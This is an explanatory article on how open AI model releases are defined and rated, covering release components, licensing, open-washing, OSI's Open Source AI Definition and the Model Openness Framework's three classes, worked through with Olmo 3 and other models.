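# Degrees of openness in AI models, open-washing, and how safety and transparency ratings treat them

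## What an open model release contains and what a rating measures

The openness of an AI model depends on which parts of it the developer lets other people obtain and what they may do with them. Some developers let the public use a model only through a website or a paid API. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone can download to run and change the model on their own machines. A few also publish the training data and the code. Many developers call their release "open source" regardless of how much they withhold, although the term's meaning, fairly settled in software, is disputed for AI models. Several organizations now grade models or their developers on openness, transparency or safety, and each must decide how much credit, if any, to give these releases.

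### The parts of a release

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer published nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released it in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, use the term "model flow" for all the stages, data and code behind a model. Ai2's researchers started with about 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text, including web pages and scientific PDFs. They used data-processing code to remove duplicates and choose a mixture of roughly 6 trillion tokens for pretraining, the first and longest stage. They then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of material rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. This produced a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the researchers turned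 it into several variants, using example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards for answers that a program could check. Throughout the process, they saved intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training.

The table lists the components of a release in roughly the order a developer makes them. The uses mostly follow the catalogue that Marda (2024) compiled for Mozilla in *Technical Readout*.

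| Component | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Search it for bias, private material or copied test questions, and trace a model's behavior to its sources |
| Data-processing code | See how the developer filtered the raw text, and repeat the procedure on other text |
| Training code | Train the model again, on the same data or on new data |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when an ability appeared, or restart training from that point with another method |
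| Final weights | Run the model privately, adapt it to a task, and study its internals |
| Inference code | Get answers out of the model efficiently and build it into a product |
| Evaluation code and results | Repeat the developer's tests and compare models on equal terms |
| Model card | Check which uses the developer intended or advised against |
| Technical report | Follow the developer's method closely enough to attempt a replication |

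Most models called "open source" come with the weights, but their developers keep the data and training process private, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. These are usually called open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights. The weights may be enough for building a product, but they are less likely to be enough for research. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where many experimenters start from open-weight models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. If that data contained the test questions, rewarding the model at random can raise its test score as much as rewarding it for correct answers. Without the data, the experimenter cannot check whether this is why the score rose.

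Checkpoints are useful in a similar way. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 of them for a later suite of five small models, saved mostly every 1,000 training steps, so that a researcher can compare two training methods from the same starting point.

### Why the license matters as well

The license on a released file determines what people may do with it. An open license lets anyone use, study, modify and share the material for any purpose. A use restriction is a license term that bars some users, uses, regions or business sizes. Olmo 3 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open software license, according to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*. A company may therefore build Olmo 3 into a product and sell that product without asking Ai2. Meta also offers the weights of its Llama models for download, but under a license with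 use restrictions.

A model with an open license can still have a controlled download. The Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has Apache 2.0 weights, but downloaders must first agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the download page records their agreement. Because Apache 2.0 allows them to share the weights with others, this step probably serves more as a notice and a way to send out updates than as a barrier.

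Software licenses fit model releases rather badly because they were developed for source code, which programmers write, read and edit. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. As Riehle (2024) points out, this definition covers the freedom to use, modify and distribute the software, but not how the developers work. A model has no single equivalent of source code, since a computer calculates its weights from the training data. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask whether the dataset is therefore the source code of the weights, or whether the weights themselves are what a person would want in order to make changes. They leave the question open, and in practice the answer depends on the change. Adapting a model to a new task usually starts from the weights, while removing the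 influence of a fraudulent document may require the data and a new training run.

Much training data belongs to other people, and a developer cannot grant rights it does not hold. Privacy law or a lack of consent may also rule out publication. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute over whether training data counts as "source" as unresolved. OSI's Open Source AI Definition requires a detailed description of the training data, called "data information", rather than the data itself. The Model Openness Framework addresses the licensing problem by asking for a suitable type of open license for each type of component.

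Even a complete set of files under perfect licenses does not include the hardware. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the final training run of Olmo 3 Think 32B, the larger reasoning variant, took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors and would cost $2.75 million at market rates, excluding the earlier research. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes the general point that a system can carry an open-source license and remain out of reach for most people because the data, computers and expertise are elsewhere.

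### Openness, transparency and safety

Openness, transparency and safety are different things, though people often use "open" and "transparent" as synonyms and can easily go on to assume that an open model is safe. Openness is about what others may obtain and use. Transparency is about how much a developer discloses about a model and its own practices, whether or not anyone can download the model. Safety is about how well the developer identifies, reduces and governs the harms the model could cause.

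A developer can be open without being very transparent. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report, so outsiders can run the model on their own computers but know little about how Meta made it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the 2025 edition of a transparency index, in which Meta scored 31 out of 100. Meta scored 60 a year earlier, though the index's criteria changed in between. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95. Developers who publish weights disclose more on average than those who do not, but the average is a poor guide to any one developer. A company could also write at length about its data, tests and accidents while keeping the weights on its own servers.

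Safety is harder to attribute to a release, because much of it lies outside the model. Basdevant and colleagues treat safeguards as an attribute of the whole system. A company that runs a chatbot can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them gets only the safeguards the developer trained into them.

People disagree about what this implies for openness. Ai2 holds that openness is itself a safety practice, and reports that independent researchers have used its published components to find unintended model behaviors and gaps in medical knowledge that a closed system would have hidden. This is a developer's account of its own releases, but the mechanism is plausible. People who consider releasing weights hazardous answer that anyone can modify and redistribute them with no central control, and that the developer cannot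 recall them. Smith and colleagues complicate both positions by noting that recent work traces many harms to how capable and how widely available a model is, and that popular closed models are both very capable and widely available. On that view, the quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the extra harm that a release makes possible beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. This risk may be close to nothing for a tiny research model and large for a very capable one, for which nobody can measure it well in advance. That uncertainty is one reason some people would score openness and safety separately and let readers weigh them.

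### Pass or fail, levels, and scores

A judgment of openness can be a pass-or-fail verdict, a place in an ordered series of levels or classes, or a number. In an early attempt at levels, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged systems from 2018 to 2022 along a line with six positions:

- Fully closed: outsiders get nothing, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps. OpenAI put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms in the meantime.
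- Hosted: people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- Cloud-based or API: other people's programs can query the model and sometimes adapt it, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable: the weights are available but some component, such as the training data, is not.
- Fully open: every component is available, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model from a community of over 1,000 researchers.

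More open releases make audits and outside research easier but risk harder to control, so the gradient is a set of tradeoffs, as Solaiman presents it, rather than a ranking from worse to better. It has limits as a measure of openness. Staged release is more a timetable than a degree of access, and the positions describe what people can obtain, not what a license permits. "Downloadable" covers both a model that lacks only its training data and one that lacks everything except the weights. Solaiman concedes that the gradient does not capture every component.

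The Columbia Convening took up that problem on February 29, 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, nonprofit laboratories and civil society to work out what "open" should mean for AI. In the resulting framework, Basdevant and colleagues replaced the single line with a grid. It divides a model's artifacts into datasets, code and weights, each with its own subdivisions, and each can have documentation, safeguards and a license. They deliberately set no minimum for openness. They also sorted earlier proposals into gradients such as Solaiman's, scores such as a Radboud University project that grades chat models on 13 criteria, and binary tests such as the definition OSI was then drafting. Their placement of the Model Openness Framework among the binary tests is imperfect because it has three classes, but it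 makes some sense, since a model either passes or fails the requirements for each class.

A rating can combine its criteria using gates or an additive score. A gate is a criterion that a release must meet to earn any credit, or to enter a given class, however well it does on the other criteria. An additive score is a total in which points on some criteria can offset a failure on others.

A release with open weights, code and documentation but secret training data fails a rating that requires open data, but scores 75 percent on one that gives the four components equal credit. Which rating is fairer depends on what the recipient wants to do with the release. Marda reports an observation from the convening that some benefits appear only when several components are open together. Reproducing a research result might take code, data and weights, in which case having only two of them would be of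 little use. For a hospital that wants to run a chatbot on its own server, partial credit is reasonable.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a release open or open source when its components or license do not support the claim. The Open University's *What is openwashing and how can you avoid it* credits Michelle Thorne, later of Mozilla, with first defining the word in 2009 as "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". She modeled it on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. The education writer Audrey Watters made the word more widely known with a tweet from about 2012, which she repeats in *From “Open” to Justice* (Watters, 2014). She defines it as marketing that gives a company the look of open source and open licensing while it continues proprietary practices.

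Smith and colleagues describe AI developers who market their systems as open in order to influence policymakers and regulators as well as customers, while withholding the components that outsiders would need to scrutinize or reuse those systems.

Some writers are sceptical of the open-washing accusation. Riehle sees it as a culture war within the open source community, where some people expect an open development process but the definition requires only certain rights. His point holds for software, where a critic can check the license. For a model, critics must first agree on which components the license must cover. Watters came to doubt that stricter wording would help at all. In *From Open to Justice* (2014), a talk she posted on Hack Education, she rejects both a clearer definition and more fights over adherence to a particular license. Raters still need a definition, because they can't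 score models without a rule.

Anyone who rates AI developers has to decide whether releasing more components should raise or lower a safety score. Ai2's published checkpoints and data give outside researchers more to inspect, but also give everyone else more to modify. A false "open source" label can also distort a rating. A rater who accepts the label gives credit for data and rights that the developer never provided. A rater who checks each component can still give too high a total score if the points for a good technical report make up for the missing data.

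## The Open Source AI Definition: a pass-or-fail test

Under the Open Source AI Definition, an AI system is either open source or it isn't. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 in October 2024. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, defended the all-or-nothing design at a conference the next year, according to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). He acknowledged that some people describe openness as a spectrum, but called open source a "binary gate threshold". Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have different kinds of license, but both count as open source because they meet the same minimum requirements.

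The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) older definition, for software, requires developers to supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing the program. When OSI turned to AI, nobody knew clearly what that form would be for a model, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of OSI's new definition is an attempt to specify that form.

### What a system must include

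The definition begins with four freedoms, which the Open Source Initiative took from the Free Software Definition. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The freedom to use it for any purpose excludes every use restriction. Studying and modifying take more than permission, so OSI also requires access to the "preferred form to make modifications", which for machine learning has three elements:

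- Data information: a complete description of the training data, covering where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the public data and all the data that others can get from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to find it.
- Code: everything the developer used to process the data and to train, test and run the system, under an OSI-approved license.
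- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms. Intermediate checkpoints are an example of what a developer might include here, and OSI does not insist on them.

OSI wrote "terms" instead of "license" for the parameters because it takes no position on whether copyright covers them. The terms must guarantee all four freedoms, whatever legal form they take. They may also require people to release modified versions under the same terms, as some software licenses do.

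These requirements apply even if a company calls only its weights open source. It must still provide the data information and the code that produced them. Weights released under Apache 2.0 without these have an open license but are not open source in OSI's sense. Much of the industry ignores this, and OSI complained in 2025 that many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights only.

The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". "Skilled person" is a legal term for someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence to do a certain job. Patent law similarly requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for others in the field to make it. A model meets the standard if a competent machine-learning engineer, with no help from the original developer, could gather comparable data, run the published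 code and end up with a comparable model. OSI does not define how close "substantially equivalent" has to be.

### How training data became optional

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says it consulted interested groups in early 2023 and opened a public drafting process that October. It called the method co-design, meaning that the people who would build, use or be subject to open source AI helped write the definition. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part. Volunteer groups examined existing systems and judged which components someone would need to study and modify them. They rated the code for training and data processing above the training data.

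That result shaped draft 0.0.8, which listed the original datasets as optional and required data information in their place. A system could now pass without publishing its data, though the Open Source Initiative (OSI) still describes openly shareable data as the best way to let people study a system. The draft set off what OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* calls a heated debate.

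The critics won some concessions. Draft 0.0.8 asked for enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". By the first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative had dropped that phrase and asked for enough information to "build" such a system. Version 1.0 also requires developers to list the public and purchasable data they used, so describing only the kind of material is no longer enough.

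Some participants wanted the definition to require the dataset itself. *OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, a counter-draft of the second release candidate, counted the training data as part of a model and required it for anything called open source weights. Others proposed that developers publish synthetic data wherever they could not legally share the real data, but OSI thought this approach was expensive and untested at scale. A third group wanted to call a system open source only if all its components were. OSI answered that the GNU project, which began the free software movement, had always accepted some exceptions, such as for system libraries, to get more free tools. Another group wanted to exclude datasets built by crawling the web because they considered crawling theft. OSI replied that large data companies had already acquired the rights to such data and were trading it, so a ban would leave the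 data's value with those companies.

### The argument over whether data is source code

OSI's strongest argument is about privacy. Patients may agree to let researchers train a model on their records without agreeing to let anyone publish them. If open source required the dataset, no model trained on real patient records could qualify, even if its developer released everything else. OSI makes a similar point about Indigenous knowledge, much of which has protections that rule out open sharing. A critic can accept all this and still answer that some models should go without the label, because a withheld component is unavailable however good the reason for withholding it.

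According to an article on the definition by All Things Open, which organizes an annual open source conference, the European Union allows developers to mine copyrighted text for training but not to redistribute it. A European developer could therefore train a model legally but break the law by publishing the dataset. Even material that looks free may be restricted. OSI gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, over which the Italian state claims a form of copyright.

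Legal differences between countries are a particular problem for a pass-or-fail test. The Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. OSI notes that sharing it appears to be legal in Japan and may or may not be legal in the EU. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or Pythia and every product built on it might have stopped being open source when the dataset went offline. Requiring data information instead avoids this, because a description of the data stays valid after the data is gone. It also covers federated learning, in which many computers train a model on data that never leaves them, so there is no single dataset to publish.

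OSI adds that openness about data invites lawsuits, while secretive companies have probably trained on the same questionable material and are much harder to catch. This is a less convincing defense of the compromise, because a complete list of sources also helps a copyright holder's lawyers. A developer who meets the data information requirement therefore still takes on much of the risk.

Critics mainly reply that training data is a model's source code and the weights are like a compiled program, so someone with only the weights cannot see why training produced those values. OSI rejects the comparison. People write the Linux kernel's source code line by line, and anyone can rebuild the same program from it. A model learns its behavior during training, and even its creators have trouble repeating that process exactly.

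OSI has shown that data differs from source code, but not that people can do without data. OSI is mostly right about modifying a model, since most changes start from the finished weights, but the critics have the better argument about studying one. OSI says its definition makes it possible to check a model for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. But even a careful description of several billion web pages does not reveal which ones an attacker altered, so someone has to search the text to find them.

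The definition also leaves unclear how much data a developer may withhold. OSI states that data which can be freely copied and reshared "must be shared", and counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. Version 1.0 itself requires a description and a list of sources, and Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, a French guide for general readers, finds no clause requiring developers to publish a dataset. If a developer compiled a dataset it could legally share but kept it private, the model would fail under OSI's explanation but could arguably pass under the definition's wording. A rater applying the test would have to choose one reading and disclose which.

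### Whether a description is enough to rebuild a model

Nobody could reproduce the same weights from a description of the training data, and it would be difficult even with the data itself. A model with similar general abilities is a more realistic aim. OSI imagines a developer who trained on text licensed from Reddit. A second developer without that license could train on Reddit posts from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. With the same code and the same public sources for everything else, the second model would probably write and reason roughly as well as the first, although small differences in data can matter more than expected.

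A rebuilt model is much less likely to match the original in particular behaviors. A model's biases, the passages it has memorized and its mistakes on rare subjects can depend on a few documents. In OSI's hospital example, the developer describes its confidential patient data in enough detail that another hospital can assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The second hospital may well get a useful diagnostic model, but it cannot find out whether the first model learned something false from the first hospital's records.

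Descriptions also become outdated. When web pages change or vanish, the list of public sources points to material that nobody can retrieve. OSI admits this and hopes communities will develop standards and tools to deal with it.

The standard is hard to test because a training run like Olmo 3's costs millions of dollars, and a reviewer is unlikely to pay for a second one just to check the documentation. In practice, the reviewer reads the documents and judges whether a skilled person could use them to repeat the training, and two competent reviewers might well disagree.

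### Which models passed

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition while OSI was still drafting it. The table combines the results OSI lists alongside version 1.0 with the reasons it gave at draft 0.0.8.

| Model | Result | Deciding component |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) | Pass | None missing |
| BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder (BigCode) | Fail, but would probably pass under other terms | License on the weights, which restricts use |
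| Falcon (TII) | Fail, but the two accounts differ | Data information in the earlier account, license in the later one |
| Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Mixtral (Mistral) | Fail | Data information |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Fail | Missing components, unsuitable terms or both |

OSI noted that Grok, Llama and Mistral's models would fail even under a perfect license because their developers did not share information about their training data. OSI also objects to the Llama license itself. BLOOM fails because of what its license forbids, although its developers published far more than Meta did. The verdict does not distinguish these two cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to a buyer who needed to inspect the training process.

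Falcon's two results may differ because the draft changed or because different people reviewed the model. Differing results are to be expected when the decision depends on how much documentation is sufficient.

OSI says these results were part of the drafting process and "not certifications of any kind". It reviews licenses and other legal terms but does not assess individual AI systems, just as it has never assessed software projects. Lists of "OSAID-compliant" models circulate, but Clubic warns that these are evaluations by third parties, not OSI.

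The definition comes with a checklist, which takes its components from the Model Openness Framework and sorts them into required and optional. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) describes it as a learning tool and "not an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI". One reason is that the list suits generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, but fits other kinds of machine learning poorly. The more serious reason is that the data requirement can be hard to check. A developer who publishes the dataset should satisfy it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to judge from a research paper, technical report or data card whether the description of the data meets the standard, and OSI says this needs more research. The checklist is therefore dependable for a model like OLMo, whose status nobody disputes, but gives little help with the models that the data information requirement was meant to let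 in. Someone who used it as a tick-box form could pass a model based on a vague technical report.

### No safety criterion, and no restrictions on use

The definition does not address safety. OSI says the definition neither enforces nor prevents responsible development, and calls the responsible use of AI, including government regulation, "a separate conversation". OSI does take part in that conversation. When the US government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open models, OSI's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) framed the issue as whether the government would protect what the open source community had built.

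OSI's checklist makes the model card, evaluation data and evaluation results optional, so a model can pass even if its developer has published no safety tests and no statement of what the model is for. A very capable and dangerous model with excellent documentation would also pass. A safety rater might reasonably give credit for the required data and code because outside researchers can examine them, but a pass is not evidence that anyone has.

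The definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, so it also excludes restrictions that a developer adds to prevent harm. The best-known restrictions of this kind are in the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of behavioral-use licenses that let anyone download, modify and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list. BLOOM and StarCoder have licenses of this type.

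The case for RAIL is that once developers release a model's weights, they have little control over its use except through the license terms. If a firm built a harassment tool on the model, a behavioral-use clause would give the developer legal grounds to act, even in a country with no law against the tool. Such a clause might also persuade a cautious developer to publish a model it would otherwise withhold.

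The Open Source Initiative (OSI) timeline lists a session, held during the drafting, on whether OpenRAIL licenses, the more permissive of the RAIL licenses, should count as open source. OSI concluded that they should not. It holds that terms for parameters may not restrict the field of use or discriminate against people, and that law and regulation should deal with harmful uses. OSI later argued that governments give open source AI special treatment because they expect it to spread innovation, and that hidden limits on use undermine that expectation.

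A license restrains people who fear being sued, but not a fraudster who runs the weights on a private computer without the developer ever knowing. RAIL clauses should therefore work better against identifiable companies than against the misuse that worries people most about open weights. If courts decide that copyright does not cover weights, a developer would probably also have to rely on contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to one. A drawback of OSI's rule is that it denies the open source label to developers who use one of the few ways they have to limit misuse. It is hard to measure how much harm these clauses prevent, because there is no record of the companies that read the license and dropped their plans.

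BLOOM fails the definition because of a clause its developers meant as a safety measure. A safety score that gave points for meeting the definition would therefore mark BLOOM down for that clause, even though a score that gave points for having a use policy would mark it up.

Mozilla prefers describing degrees of openness to a pass-or-fail test. Its *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), by a co-author of the Columbia Convening's framework, restates that framework's case against a single yes-or-no test and against judging safety from the model alone. Neither Mozilla nor OSI expects a label on the weights to settle whether a model is safe, but they differ over whether a partly open release should get a yes-or-no verdict.

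### Where revision stands in late 2026

Even supporters expected version 1.0 to change. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* found it sufficient for the main real-world cases but said some aspects needed further work. *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, a 2025 session at the All Things Open conference, was due to give an update on recommendations to OSI's board for steps toward a new version. OSI has also asked for examples from biotechnology, medicine and computer vision, where it has less experience.

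In June 2026, the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year fellowship with Duke University to study what it should mean to call an AI system open source. The first fellow, Gabriel Toscano, is to analyze models released since version 1.0, such as Google's Gemma 4 family, and organize meetings that might build a consensus. Google is one of the fellowship's sponsors, which doesn't discredit the research but is relevant to any verdict on Gemma.

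Toscano presented "The State of Open Source AI in 2026" at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, in October, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). OSI held the first of its Open Source AI Salons in Raleigh on October 21 and scheduled a second for Barcelona on October 27. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes them as small conversations about the future of the definition and its practical use, in which participants can test ideas and find out where they disagree. They take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. In its invitation to the Raleigh meeting, *Open Source AI Salon*, OSI asked guests not to forward it, to keep the group small and expert. These conditions probably make for franker talk than the public forum did, but critics who felt that OSI overruled them on training data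 may be less happy with a process they can't watch.

A separate dispute concerns the "OSI-approved terms" that the definition requires for weights. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, at OSI's encouragement, submitted the OpenMDW license for approval. The license is meant for releases in which software is only one small part, and it already covers 19 Nvidia models and some from IBM and others, according to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026). The discussion had passed 90 messages by early September, and RedMonk thought that objections to the license's triggers and definitions might still prevent its approval. Duane O'Brien, who succeeded Maffulli, wrote in the Open Source Initiative's *Linux’s 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026) that OSI still needs to find out whether the licenses and review processes it developed for software will work for models, and that the process will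 be messy.

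## The Model Openness Framework: three classes of release

The Model Openness Framework places a model release in one of three classes according to what the developer published and under which licenses. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) took the component list for its checklist from this framework. White, Haddad and colleagues' *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) proposed it as a defense against open-washing and a guide for developers who want to release more. The paper was written mostly by members of the Generative AI Commons, a group that anyone can join at LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts AI projects. In December 2024 the group condensed the paper into a list of requirements, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024).

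### Completeness and openness

White and colleagues argue that "open" has come to mean too many things. A developer who calls a model open may mean that anyone can download it, that its license is permissive, that the release includes extras such as the dataset, or that the documentation is thorough. White and colleagues therefore assess completeness, which depends on which components the developer has released, separately from openness. They use "openness" in a narrower sense, which depends on whether each released component has an open license.

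A release can easily be complete but not open, or the reverse. If a company publishes its weights, code and data but forbids commercial use of them, the release is complete but fails the openness test. A release of only the weights, under a standard permissive license, is open but very incomplete.

To earn a class, a release needs every required component on that class's list, and all of them except the datasets need an open license. White and colleagues prefer these pass-or-fail requirements to a calculated index because developers can see exactly what to publish next. They also warn against reading the classes as degrees of openness. Like OSI, they consider a license either open or not, and the classes only rank how complete an open release is.

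The license must also suit the type of component:

- Code needs a software license that OSI has approved, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.
- Documentation needs an open content license, ideally CC-BY-4.0, which lets people reuse a text if they credit its source.
- Data needs an open data license, such as the Linux Foundation's own CDLA-Permissive-2.0.

The framework classes model weights as data. White and colleagues consider software licenses unsuitable for weights because most never mention data or the right to modify and redistribute a model's parameters. They worry that a developer could use this gap to demand royalties once a model became popular, though they admit that no court has tested the idea. In the specification, LF AI & Data prefers a data license for weights but also accepts any OSI-approved license, including Apache 2.0, which many open-weight models use.

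### What each class requires

The lowest class is Class III (Open Model), followed by Class II (Open Tooling) and Class I (Open Science). Each class includes everything in the classes below it. The table follows the specification.

| Component | Type | Lowest class that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture (the code that defines the network's structure) | Code | III |
| Final weights | Data | III |
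| Technical report | Documentation | III |
| Evaluation results | Documentation | III |
| Model card | Documentation | III |
| Data card (a summary of what a dataset contains and how the developer collected it) | Documentation | III |
| Sample outputs | Data or code | III, optional |
| Training, validation and testing code | Code | II |
| Inference code | Code | II |
| Evaluation code | Code | II |
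| Evaluation data | Data | II |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Code | II |
| Research paper | Documentation | I |
| Datasets | Data | I |
| Data preprocessing code | Code | I |
| Intermediate weights and training logs | Data | I |
| Model metadata, such as software versions | Data | I, optional |

A Class III release lets people run the model, adapt it and sell products that use it, although they may have to write their own inference code. A Class II release also lets them check the developer's benchmark claims and see how the training worked. A Class I release also lets them search the training data and try to build a similar model.

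That makes 17 components, whereas White and colleagues describe 16, mostly because they treat the weights as one component, requiring the final version for Class III and the intermediate ones for Class I. The specification counts the two separately. The paper's numbered list also has 17 items, but only because the last is a configuration file, a machine-readable inventory of the release and its licenses. The specification doesn't count that file and is inconsistent about whether developers must include it.

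Other accounts of the framework also differ from the specification in places. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, mark the supporting libraries as optional. Under the specification, developers should publish these libraries, and must if they wrote them. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*, a beginner's introduction, lists "key datasets" in Class II, which could mislead someone hoping to inspect the training data. The only data Class II requires is the data used to test the model, and developers may omit even that if it comes from a well-known public benchmark.

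Developers can include the data card in the model card. A research paper can replace the technical report, and a sufficiently detailed technical report can replace the research paper.

Datasets are an exception to the license rule. A Class I developer must provide them, but the specification accepts any license, including none. The paper by White and colleagues calls for an open license, although a participant on OSI's forum quoted a version of the paper that already accepted any license or none. The reason given there was that most pretraining data is under copyright, so the developer has no right to license it. Class I therefore gives people access to the data without necessarily giving them the right to reuse it. A model that a hospital trains on confidential patient records would probably never get beyond Class II, because the hospital could not provide the records under any license.

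### Classifying Olmo 3

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released with nearly all its components, is a convenient example for working through the rules.

1. The reviewer lists what Ai2 published: weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data, code for processing the data and for training and testing the model, a long technical report, and cards describing the models and datasets.
2. The reviewer matches these to the framework's components. The technical report contains the evaluation results and is detailed enough to serve as the research paper too.
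3. The reviewer checks the licenses. OSI has approved Apache 2.0, so it passes for the code, and the specification accepts it for the weights. The datasets pass under any license. The report and the cards each need an open license of their own. Suppose that they have one.
4. The reviewer starts at Class III and moves up until something is missing. Nothing obvious is missing at any level, so Olmo 3 comes out in Class I.

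The specification also requires optimizer states, "when applicable", with both the final and the intermediate weights. These are the running values that a training program needs to resume where it stopped. Many developers publish weights without optimizer states, so a literal reading might exclude many models from every class.

Small changes to the release have very uneven effects.

| Change to the Olmo 3 release | New class | Reason |
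|---|---|---|
| Ai2 puts a noncommercial license on the datasets | Class I | Datasets may have any license |
| Ai2 withholds the datasets | Class II | Only Class I requires them |
| Ai2 puts a noncommercial license on the training code | Class III | The code counts as missing, and Class III does not need it |
| Ai2 adds a use restriction to the license on the weights | None | Every class needs openly licensed weights |
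| Ai2 omits the data card | None | Every class needs a data card |

The last result is odd, because the release would still include the data that the card summarizes. Ai2 could fix the problem by adding a few paragraphs to the model card, while a company that restricts its weights for commercial reasons may never want to change the license, yet neither release gets a class. White and colleagues write in their step-by-step instructions that a model meets Class III "at a minimum when using open licenses", which might let the release without a data card qualify. But their description of Class III requires every listed component, and that seems the safer rule to follow.

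BLOOM doesn't qualify for any of the three classes because of its use restrictions, which also keep it from meeting OSI's definition. Models fine-tuned from a restricted model have the same problem, since White and colleagues hold that they inherit the original license. Labeling a fine-tuned Llama model Apache 2.0 would therefore not qualify it for Class III.

Apertus 1.5 is harder to classify because people must accept a policy before downloading it. Its Apache 2.0 license meets the framework's requirements, but White and colleagues exclude projects that "implement any form of restrictions or acceptable uses". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the policy disqualifies the model.

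### Where the Open Source AI Definition falls

OSI's requirements for code and data fall between Class II and Class I, so they match none of the three classes. OSI requires training code, which Classes II and I require but Class III does not. It also requires the code for preprocessing data, which only Class I requires. However, Class I requires the datasets themselves, while OSI requires only data information.

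OSI requires less documentation and evaluation than Class III does, because its checklist makes the model card and the evaluation results optional. A model could therefore meet OSI's definition of open source and not qualify for any class. A Class I model should normally meet OSI's definition, but a Class II model might not.

### The Model Openness Tool

The Linux Foundation introduced a beta version of the Model Openness Tool at a conference in Paris in 2024. According to LF AI & Data, the user fills in a web form with 16 questions about a model's components and their licenses, and the tool returns a class of 1, 2 or 3. It also produces the configuration file and a badge that developers can display with their code.

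Developers are supposed to fill in the form for their own models, partly because outsiders have trouble finding everything. In the OSI forum thread *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a contributor recalls that the volunteers who tested the draft definition had more trouble locating each component than with the definition's wording. The original developer knows where the files are and can link to them.

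The developer also has the most to gain from a good result, and no central authority checks the answers. White and colleagues rely on users to file disputes and on developers to worry about their reputations. This may work for a famous model with thousands of critical users, but the developer of an obscure model could link to a sample of its training data, claim Class I, and keep the badge until somebody complained.

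False claims about licenses are fairly easy to catch because anyone can open the license file, but false claims about completeness are much harder to detect. A person who downloads two trillion words of training text can't easily tell that the developer used three trillion. A safety or transparency rating that copied the badge would also copy the error, so a careful rater would start from the tool's links and inspect the components.

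Another weakness of the configuration file is that it doesn't distinguish a dataset released under restrictive terms from one the developer never published, because White and colleagues tell developers to leave out any component that lacks an open license. Researchers who could accept the restrictions would have to search elsewhere to learn that the data exists.

### Objections on OSI's forum

When OSI adopted the framework's component list in 2024, some participants in its public forum objected. In *Concerns and feedback on anchoring on the Model Openness Framework*, amanda casari, Google's lead for open source and AI, complained that the framework did not group components neutrally, reflected particular views about which intellectual property law applied to each one, and did not fit the way developers share models. After trying to use it as a volunteer reviewer for OSI, casari asked for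 examples of people applying it in practice.

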